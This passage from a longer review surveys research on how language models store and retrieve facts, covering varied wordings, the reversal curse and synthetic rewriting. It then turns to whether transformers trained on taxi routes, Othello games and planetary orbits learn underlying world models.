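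Direct evidence from language is limited. Kwon and colleagues cite experiments from 2025 in which in-context learning on language data generally succeeded only within the training distribution. Voigt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that large models score well on programming tests partly because their training data contain problems similar to almost any test problem. The networks Voigt and colleagues trained had at most eight layers and wrote each program without intermediate reasoning, so their low scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

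## Language models given each fact in one wording or in many

Researchers can count the wordings of a single fact much more easily than the tasks in a large language model's training text, and several groups have varied the number of wordings.

A language model learns to predict each word of a text from the words before it. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words.) For a text of $T$ words, training reduces the loss

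$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, $w_t$.

Suppose a training text begins "Maria Lund was born on 4 May 1971. She grew up in Tulsa." A model that has memorised this text predicts "Tulsa" when given all the words before it. The question "Where did Maria Lund grow up?" contains the name but not the date or the phrase "She grew up in", so the model may answer incorrectly even if its loss on the original text is low.

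### A hundred thousand invented people

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested this with 100,000 invented people. Each had a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. Each biography gave one fact per sentence and named the person only in the first sentence.

The researchers trained small language models from scratch on everyone's biographies, then on questions and answers about half of the people. They tested the models on the same questions about the other half.

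| Biographies for each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One, with the facts in the same order for everyone | 9.7% |
| One, with the facts in random order | 4.4% |
| Five, worded differently, with the facts in the same order | 41% |
| Five, with the same sentences in random orders | 70% |
| Five, worded differently and in random orders | 96.6% |

The model in the first row had memorised the biographies, since it predicted the first token of each fact correctly more than 99% of the time. It did best on birth dates (33%), which always came straight after the name. More repetition did not solve the problem, even in a model more than five times as large that went through each biography 1,350 times.

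The single biographies contained enough information to answer the questions. When the researchers mixed questions about half of the people into the training data from the start, accuracy on questions about the other half was 86.6%, even with one biography per person in a fixed order.

### Why varied wording ties a fact to the name

In the fixed order, the model always sees the birth date before it predicts the birth city. There were 67,200 possible dates and 46 ways to word the sentence about them, so the date and its wording almost always identify one person. The rule "this date, in this wording, goes with Tulsa" therefore fits the training text about as well as "Maria Lund goes with Tulsa". This shortcut is useless for a question that gives only the name. Later facts have even more such shortcuts, because more facts come before them.

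If we add a second biography that begins "Maria Lund calls Tulsa her home town" and gives the date afterwards, the name can help to predict "Tulsa" but the date can't. Rewording separates the fact from a particular phrase, and reordering separates it from the facts that previously came before it. Over several biographies, the name is the only cue that always comes before the fact, so a model that uses the name gets a lower average loss.

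A single shuffled biography does not have this effect, because each person's facts still come in only one order. Shuffling also means the birth date no longer always follows the name, which probably explains the drop from 9.7% to 4.4%.

Allen-Zhu and Li looked for this difference inside the models by freezing each one and training a simple classifier to predict a person's facts from the model's internal state at different points in the biography. For the model trained on one fixed biography per person, the classifier's accuracy on the employer was about 2% until just before the employer's name, where it rose to about 100%. For the model trained on five varied biographies per person, accuracy was already close to 100% before the first fact. When they gave the models only a name, the classifier's accuracy closely matched how well each model answered questions.

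Varying the biographies of some people can also improve accuracy on questions about others. Allen-Zhu and Li kept one biography for each of the original people and added another 100,000 people with five varied biographies each. Accuracy on questions about the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding general text instead did not help, so the extra biographies apparently taught the model to attach this kind of fact to a name.

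Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, found a similar effect. They taught two copies of a small model the capitals of 1,000 fictional countries. One copy saw each capital in five forms, including a question and a label ("Capital of X:"), and the other saw only statements. Both copies then learned 1,000 new capitals from identical statements.

Both copies of the model could complete "The capital of X is" for over 99% of the new capitals tested. When the prompt was "- Capital of X:", the copy trained on five forms was right 97.7% of the time and the other copy was never right. Training the other copy four times as long on the new capitals did not help. The facts were still stored in its weights. When the researchers replaced its internal state just before the answer with the state produced by "The capital of X is", it answered correctly 96.3% of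 the time.

The 97.7% score overstates how flexible the first copy had become, because the test prompt differed from a practised form only by a dash. On two prompts less like the practised forms, it scored 23% ("X capital:") and 17% ("X's capital is").

### Facts learned in one direction

In all of Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, the name came before the facts. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model can also recall a name from a fact. They fine-tuned (further trained) the language model GPT-3 on short descriptions of invented celebrities, such as the director of an invented film.

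For 30 celebrities, the name always came before the description, and for another 30 it always came after. Each of these facts appeared in 30 wordings, all in the same order. The researchers also included 30 other celebrities whose facts appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn that such facts are reversible.

| Order in training | Accuracy when asked in that order | Accuracy when asked in reverse |
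|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When a celebrity's name had come before the description in training, the model prompted with the description gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Larger models and a larger training set did not change this. Training on thirty wordings of each fact did not help because all thirty kept the same order.

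Berglund and colleagues suggest that models fail to reverse facts because training on "A is B" makes B more probable after A, but the loss does not include the probability of A after B. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) provide some support for this. They found that models could reverse a fact only if training had required them to predict the entity that originally came first. Even then, the models seemed to store the two directions as separate entries.

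Researchers have provided the missing training in several ways. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on both ordinary text and text with its word order reversed but names kept intact, which greatly improved performance on reversal tasks. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) describes a subtler method, adding statements such as "the wife of Alice's husband is Alice". These statements contain no information about whom Alice married, but adding them raised accuracy on reversed questions from zero to nearly 50%.

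Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 real celebrities, and it succeeded 79% of the time. For the pairs it got right, they then asked it to name the parent's child, and it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment, because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether GPT-4's training text stated each fact in one order or both. GPT-4 may also have learned to withhold information about private individuals, although models without such training showed the same pattern.

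### Rewriting a small collection

A company's documents may state each fact only once, but another language model can restate those facts in other words. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) did this in *Synthetic continued pretraining* with 265 articles and short books. They had GPT-4 list the people, places and ideas in each text and then write about how pairs and triples of them were related. GPT-4 produced 455 million tokens from the original 1.3 million.

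Training on the new text raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, from 39.5% to 56.2% on multiple-choice questions about the collection. Training on the original text alone slightly lowered accuracy, and training on plain paraphrases helped much less than training on the new text. Retrieval, which means looking up relevant passages and putting them in the prompt, gave 60.4% on its own and 62.6% when combined with the extra training.

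Yang and colleagues argue that the rewriting only rearranges what is in the source. If one passage connects A with B and another connects B with C, a new text can state the connection between A and C. In their mathematical model, accuracy after $t$ rounds of rewriting is roughly

$$p + C\Big(1 - \sum_k \mu(k)\,(1-a_k)^t\Big)$$

where $p$ is the share of connections stated in the source and $C$ is the further share that can be deduced from it. Some connections are easier to reach than others, so $\mu(k)$ is the share of type $k$ and $a_k$ is the chance that one round supplies a given connection of that type. As $t$ grows, the sum shrinks to zero and accuracy levels off at $p + C$. More rewriting cannot supply a fact that does not follow from the source.

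GPT-4 may have broken this rule by adding facts from its own training. Without the texts, it answered 51.3% of the questions correctly, far more than Llama did. Later experiments make this less likely to explain the gains in general. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on texts written by a model of the same size. It scored 66%, compared with 62% when a much larger model wrote the texts.

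Their test used obscure questions about a set of Wikipedia pages. Each rewriting method produced about 4 billion words.

| Extra training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| The original pages, repeated | 16% |
| Paraphrases | 26% |
| Synthetic questions and answers | 48% |
| Active Reading | 66% |

In Active Reading, a model proposes ways to study each page, such as making a timeline or relating a fact to something familiar, and then writes a text for each of these ways. The version in the table also took into account the type of upcoming test. Without this, the score was 63%.

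Lin and colleagues checked whether the weaker methods did worse because their texts left out the answers. For a sample of 100 questions, all the methods produced texts that contained most of the answers, and the synthetic questions contained slightly more of them than the Active Reading texts did. The Active Reading texts overlapped less in their wording, which suggests that variety explains the better results. But the methods also differ in other ways, such as how much reasoning the texts contain, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of variety.

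Instructions for paraphrasing often forbid new information. *KItCAT* (2026) reproduces instructions that call for large changes in vocabulary, sentence structure and style without adding or removing any facts. The number of useful ways to do this is limited, and paraphrasing was the first method to level off in Lin and colleagues' experiment.

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Mixed Training*, tested four existing methods on the same collection of 265 texts and found that all four levelled off below the accuracy of retrieval. They suspect that paraphrases and Active Reading vary the style but repeat the same topics, while the method based on pairs and triples varies the topics but not the style.

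Mixing synthetic questions with synthetic documents kept helping as the amount of text grew, and the score eventually reached 67.0%, slightly better than retrieval. Focusing the documents on particular questions helped further. Even questions about unrelated medical records made training more efficient, presumably because they gave the model practice in recalling facts, as the other capitals did in Jang and colleagues' experiment.

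These gains require a lot of text, because accuracy rose only with the logarithm of the amount of text. Han and colleagues estimate that a model with 14 billion parameters needs about 100 times as much synthetic text as original text to match retrieval, and one with 1.7 billion needs about 800 times as much.

Learning more documents can also interfere with what a model learned from earlier ones. When Lin and colleagues added 16 times as many Wikipedia pages, accuracy on the original questions fell substantially. A higher learning rate and more general web text restored it. General text seems important in larger projects too. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports that text rewritten in structured teaching formats is more useful than plain paraphrases, but that models still need original web pages for common-sense reasoning and varied language.

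### The same facts in the prompt

Models have much less trouble with reversals when the facts are in the prompt. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on the facts about invented celebrities from the reversal experiment. The model reversed the facts almost perfectly when the whole training set was in the prompt, but its accuracy was close to zero after fine-tuning on the same set.

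The test exaggerated the failure somewhat. Guessing among the four names would have scored 25%, but the fine-tuned model always chose names it had been trained to produce as answers. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen, 2026) removed this bias by also training Gemini 2.5 Flash to produce every name without a description. Gemini still could not reverse the facts, even in 16 attempts.

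Lampinen and colleagues found a remedy that needs no outside information. They put the training data in the prompt, asked a model to write down what followed from it, and added the results to the training set. Fine-tuning on this larger set worked about as well as having the facts in the prompt, and sometimes better.

But the benefit seems to be limited to the facts whose consequences the model has written out. Chaudhry and colleagues taught a model two separate sets of invented facts and added inferences for only one. The model's performance on the other set did not improve. In the experiments with biographies and capitals, variety in some facts did help with others, but the training text had stated the answers. Here the model had to draw conclusions that the text left unstated.

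Letting the model reason in writing before answering helped with both sets. After Chaudhry and colleagues trained it by rewarding correct answers, it became good at combining two facts, but pure reversals remained difficult. To find the diver who swam with a mythical sea monster, for example, the model recalled one name after another and checked each person's description. This replaces one reverse question with many forward ones, and it fails if the right name never comes up or the model recalls a description incorrectly. The model remained much less accurate than when the facts were in the prompt.

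### Reversals in newer models

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the Wikipedia text that came before it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without writing out their reasoning, the two models could not reliably answer questions about a quarter to a third of all the facts.

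Rewording the questions had no significant effect, so these models are not sensitive to wording as the small models were. The direction of the question still mattered. Among the facts it had stored, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% when asked in the order of the Wikipedia text and 74% when asked in reverse. Written reasoning narrowed the gap from 9 percentage points to 2. Both gaps are much smaller than GPT-4's on celebrities' parents, but the questions were different, and the web may state many of these facts in both orders.

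The gap disappeared in multiple-choice tests. Calderon and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the models have learned the connection in both directions. Alternatively, the models may have checked each listed answer in the forward direction, as the reasoning model did with the diver.

Rare facts were a larger problem than reversed ones. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited fifth. Without written reasoning, it could recall 63.3% of the stored facts from the least-visited pages and 84.6% of those from the most-visited. We would expect this gap in recall from the biography experiments if obscure facts appear online in fewer wordings, but Calderon and colleagues measured page visits and did not count wordings.

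## Planet orbits and taxi routes predicted without the underlying rule

A language model can complete a biography word for word and still be unable to answer a question about the person. Something similar can happen when a rule generates the training sequences, as when a street map determines which taxi routes are possible or the law of gravity determines how planets move. A network that predicts such sequences well may have learned the map or the law, which researchers call a world model. Because of underspecification, it may also have learned something else that gives the same answers in ordinary cases.

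### Directions through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers to give directions in Manhattan. They generated three sets of routes from New York taxi records and a map with 4,580 intersections. The first set had the shortest route for each ride. The second imitated traffic by randomly changing the lengths of the streets before finding the shortest route. The third consisted of random walks through the streets. The training data did not include the map itself. Each training sequence gave the starting intersection and the destination, then listed the turns as compass directions.

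All three networks did very well on the usual tests. Their routes were valid for 96% to 99% of new pairs of start and destination, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time. The turn each network rated most likely was legal almost every time.

However, making legal next moves is weak evidence of a world model. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns. If each column has room for 1,000 discs, a model that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, without any information about the board.

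They therefore used two stricter tests. In the compression test, two different routes lead to the same intersection with the same destination still to reach, so the taxi can legally continue in the same ways after either. The researchers sampled 30 continuations that the network considered possible after the first route. The network failed if it gave any turn in them a probability of 1% or less after the second route. The distinction test uses two routes that end in different situations, so some continuations are legal after only one of them. It measures how many of these the network also accepts after only that route.

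The researchers also tested the network on detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced its choice with a random legal turn from which the destination could still be reached.

| Training routes | Number of routes | Compression | Distinction | Valid routes without detours | With 1% detours | With 10% detours | With 50% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 2.9 million | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
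| Shortest, with traffic | 31 million | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 91 million | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The low distinction scores in the first two rows are partly unfair, because a network trained on shortest routes learns to give roundabout turns a very low probability even when they are legal, and the test counts this as an error. The detour results do not have this problem. The shortest routes averaged nearly 40 turns, so a 1% chance of a detour at each turn affects about a third of rides. About the same share of rides failed, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to ruin the route.

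### What the choice of routes changed

Training data made up of shortest routes doesn't include taxis that have gone off course. After a detour, the turns so far resemble no training route, and the network has no examples of recovering. In a random walk, any legal turn can follow any other, so the taxi often moves away from its destination and later returns. Random walks therefore show each intersection after many different sequences of turns, and this variety matters for handling detours.

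The detour test is easier for the network trained on random walks, since a detour looks much like its training data. But when the researchers replaced 75% of the network's turns with the legal turn it gave the lowest probability, only 51% of its routes were valid.

The amount of training data does not easily explain the difference between the networks. The traffic set had over ten times as many routes as the shortest-route set, and the network trained on it had 17 times as many parameters, but it handled detours no better. However, there were three times as many random walks as traffic routes, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of volume from that of variety. Random walks also have the drawback that they do not show how to find a short route.

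Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in the board game Othello. They tested two networks from earlier work, one trained on championship games and the other on artificially generated games. Both almost always made legal moves. When random legal moves replaced 10% of the networks' own, however, the network trained on championship games completed 5% of its games legally, and the other completed 97%. Championship games leave out most legal positions because good players avoid them, just as the shortest taxi routes leave out most streets.

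### The reconstructed street maps

Vafa and colleagues generated routes for 6,400 pairs of intersections and used them to draw the map that the networks' directions implied. Their algorithm started with the real intersections and added a real street whenever a turn matched one. Otherwise, it added a made-up street, choosing the one that made the largest number of following turns legal.

Even the network trained on random walks produced a map full of impossible streets. Some were labelled north-west but ran east, and others would have needed flyovers across the neighbourhood. For comparison, the researchers made a map from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate as the network's. This map was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors were not simply random.

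The researchers also introduced a distribution shift by choosing the 6,400 pairs evenly from the whole map instead of following the pattern of the training routes. The share of valid routes fell from over 95% to between 65% and 80%. The maps looked similar when the researchers used pairs from the training distribution, so the unusual pairs did not cause the strange streets.

The network may have learned a bad map, or it may have learned the streets fairly well and lost track of the taxi's position. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) traces much of the failure to losing track of position. The legal turn to which the network gives the lowest probability nearly always points away from the destination, so a series of such turns takes the taxi onto long, improbable routes where the network's record of the taxi's position becomes weak. Across seven ranges of distance, compression scores fell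 as illegal turns rose (correlation −0.957). A fix raised the compression score from 0.524 to 0.691 and the share of successful detours from 63.1% to 71.9%. Losing track of position therefore explains some of the errors, but many remain after the fix.

The training objective also matters. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports higher compression scores on the shortest-route data when networks learn to predict several turns at once instead of one. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes networks that also learn to predict their own next internal state. The map of Manhattan reconstructed from these networks looks closer to the real one.

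### Accurate orbits and strange forces

In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems. The force between a planet of mass $m_1$ and a star of mass $m_2$ at a distance $r$ is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $G$ is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a transformer trained to predict orbits would make the same step from prediction to law.

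A transformer with 109 million parameters was trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with up to ten planets, to predict a planet's next position. On new solar systems, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of assuming the planet stays where it is, and still about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

The researchers then fine-tuned the transformer to output the force on a planet instead of its position. They used the eight planets of our solar system and gave the model the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions for the other points were poor, and the forces it predicted often did not point at the sun.

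In a larger test, they fine-tuned the model on the strength of the force in 9,000 simulated systems. They then used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to summarise its predictions for other systems. They did this for five samples and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, in which distance has no effect.

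To check that the search could find the law from good predictions, they repeated the procedure with a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities. This method predicted each force from the two most similar training cases, and the search recovered Newton's law all five times.

The different formulas found for the five samples are good evidence that the transformer's predictions did not follow Newton's law. They do not establish the paper's conclusion that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. All five samples came from the predictions of one fine-tuned network, which computes a single function. If no short formula describes that function, a search restricted to short formulas may well return a different bad fit each time.

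Another possible problem is that the force on a planet depends on its mass, but a network can't work out a light planet's mass from its positions because the mass hardly affects the orbit. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by including two known forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a new transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion. The formula for its predictions, $F \propto m_1/e^{r}$, was still wrong.

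They also tested three language models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, by putting a planet's positions and a few force values in the prompt. Most of the predictions were poor. However, they did not state in the prompt that the values were forces, and much stronger models have appeared since.

### The inductive-bias probe

A network's inductive bias is its tendency to learn some rules over others when many fit the data. Vafa and colleagues designed the inductive-bias probe, a general test of whether a network that learns something new from a few examples generalises according to the true state of the world.

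Their simplest case has a few positions in a row. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa compares it to a frog that jumps between lily pads and calls out "left", "right" or "stay". Suppose there are five pads and the frog starts on pad 1:

| Calls so far | Pad | Legal next moves | Label in one random data set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 1 | Stay, right | 0 |
| Right | 2 | Left, stay, right | 1 |
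| Right, right, left | 2 | Left, stay, right | 1 |
| Right, right | 3 | Left, stay, right | 0 |

Pads 2 and 3 allow the same next moves, so the next move alone doesn't reveal whether a network distinguishes them. The difference only appears later, because the frog can jump left twice from pad 3 but only once from pad 2.

The probe starts with a network trained to predict the calls. The researchers give each pad a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the network on 100 sequences, each with the label of the pad where it ends. They record the labels the network predicts for new sequences. They repeat this with 100 random labellings, starting from the original network each time.

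If the network generalises by pad, "right" and "right, right, left" should get the same label in every repetition. "Right" and "right, right" should get the same label only about half the time, because the labels of pads 2 and 3 are unrelated. One score measures whether the network treats sequences that end in the same state alike, and another measures whether it distinguishes sequences that end in different states. On both, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

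With five pads, every network's most likely call was always legal. But the transformer scored 0.48 for treating the same pad alike and 0.68 for distinguishing different pads, compared with 0.78 and 0.92 for an LSTM. This may be because an LSTM must carry the frog's position forward in its memory, whereas a transformer can reread the whole sequence at each step.

The transformer was also worse at distinguishing pads with the same legal moves (0.63) than pads with different ones (0.71). In Othello, the gap was wider (0.46 against 0.63). When the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the whole Othello board, the predicted boards often had errors but still allowed exactly the right next moves. The networks seem to have learned enough about the board to choose a legal move and not much more.

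For orbits, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and the random labels are simple functions of these numbers. The transformer often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

A network can learn a lot that is useful about a game without scoring better on the probe. A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for distinguishing different boards, while one that had never trained on the game scored 0.71 and 0.84. But after both were fine-tuned on many games to judge which player had more pieces on the board, the transformer already trained on Othello was right 96% of the time and the other 75%.

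### Whether fine-tuning is a fair test

Fine-tuning changes the network, so it may destroy the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment to check this. They left the trained transformer unchanged and fitted a linear formula that predicts the force from the transformer's internal state. On 50 test sets outside the training range, these predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was only 0.05. A linear formula that used the planets' positions directly reached only 0.45, so much of the accuracy came from the transformer's computation.

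They also found that fine-tuning weakened the transformer's internal record of speed and distance. They blame narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. This criticism applies to the test on our solar system, but the 9,000 systems behind the five formulas had stars of 0.5 to 5 solar masses.

Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues tested networks that predicted a simulated supernova poorly, and with a linear formula they could recover almost no information about its energy from the networks. Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, apparently because the network learned the task during the test.

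Their result is a strong reason to doubt that the original transformer contained no information about force. But information that researchers can extract from a network may have little effect on what the network does. A linear formula could extract the taxi's current intersection from the shortest-route network 91% of the time on ordinary routes, yet the network still usually failed after a single detour. The recovered law of gravity was also incomplete. Symbolic regression on the extracted forces gave a $1/r^2$ term plus another function of distance and the star's mass, whereas Newton's law multiplies $1/r^2$ by both masses.

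### How the network receives positions

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame part of the failure on how Vafa and colleagues encoded the planets' positions. Vafa's group divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated the bins like words in a vocabulary. Neighbouring bins are only about 0.014 astronomical units apart (an astronomical unit is the distance from the Earth to the sun), but to an untrained network they are as unrelated as any two words. The network has to learn from the data which bins are close together before it can compute distances accurately.

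The trained network had learned the bins' coordinates only roughly. When Liu and colleagues tried to recover these coordinates from the network's codes for the bins, a linear formula explained 86% of the variation, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud.

More data helps, but slowly. In small experiments on sine waves, with $D$ training positions and $V$ bins, the unexplained share was about

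$$0.52\,D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33}$$

Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to reach the same quality. With 7,000 bins, the gains from extra data became even smaller as the data set grew.

The network can also take the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of bins. Vafa and colleagues found that this worked less well. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to small errors that accumulated as the network used its own predictions as inputs, until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training taught the network to cope with such errors. With the right amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave better forecasts than bins at every size of training set.

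### Ellipses or forces

Better encoding did not by itself lead to Newton's law. With 100 past positions available, the network learned something closer to Kepler's ellipses. Liu and colleagues then limited it to the last two positions, which are enough to calculate the next one from the force:

$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} - \Delta t^2\,\frac{GM}{\|\mathbf{r}_t\|^3}\,\mathbf{r}_t$$

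Here $\mathbf{r}_t$ is the planet's position relative to the star, $\Delta t$ is the time between positions and $M$ is the star's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the star. The table shows how much of the variation in each quantity a linear formula could recover from the network's internal state:

| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
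|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% |

This is the clearest case in which a change to an ordinary transformer led it to the physical law. But the researchers chose two positions because they already knew what Newton's equation requires. Every star in their data also had the same mass, which made the task easier than the original task. With varying masses, two positions would not be enough, because the network would also need information about how strongly the path bends.

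The network that could use 100 positions forecast orbits more accurately than the one that had learned the force. The latter used only two positions, so a small error in either had a large effect on the next predicted position, while an ellipse fitted to 100 positions averages out many of these errors. A compact law of force is therefore unnecessary for forecasting these orbits, and even a slight disadvantage. Failing to predict forces does not make the transformer brittle, because that was not its task. Failing on detours does show brittleness, because a system that gives directions should tolerate a wrong turn.

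Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that has learned the force would do better in situations unlike its training data. Little in the training data favoured learning the force over Kepler's rule. Vafa and colleagues left out the pull of planets on each other, and Liu and colleagues simulated one planet at a time, so every orbit was an ellipse. Kepler's rule and Newton's law give the same predictions for all such orbits, just as the animal and the background are equally good clues when every cow in a set of training images stands on grass. The two rules would give different predictions for planets that noticeably disturb each other's paths. These experiments therefore do not show that a transformer trained on richer orbits would fail to learn about gravity.

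Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the bins and changed other parts of the training. Some of their transformers also learned to predict a planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. This reduced the mean squared error of position forecasts from 1.08 to 0.14 in the original three pairs of runs, although the results varied greatly between runs. In a larger set of five, predicting angular momentum beat predicting a similar but non-constant quantity only three times, so the benefit may not come specifically from the physical law.

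The version that predicted forces best used positions relative to the star and learned how its internal state changes as a planet moves. After fine-tuning on 25 known forces per orbit, its predicted force directions had an average agreement of 0.54 with the true ones, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.34 for the ordinary transformer. When the researchers doubled the star's mass without further fine-tuning, the figures fell to 0.41 and 0.27. Doubling the mass doesn't change the direction of the force at a given position, so a network that had learned Newton's law would have scored the same as before.
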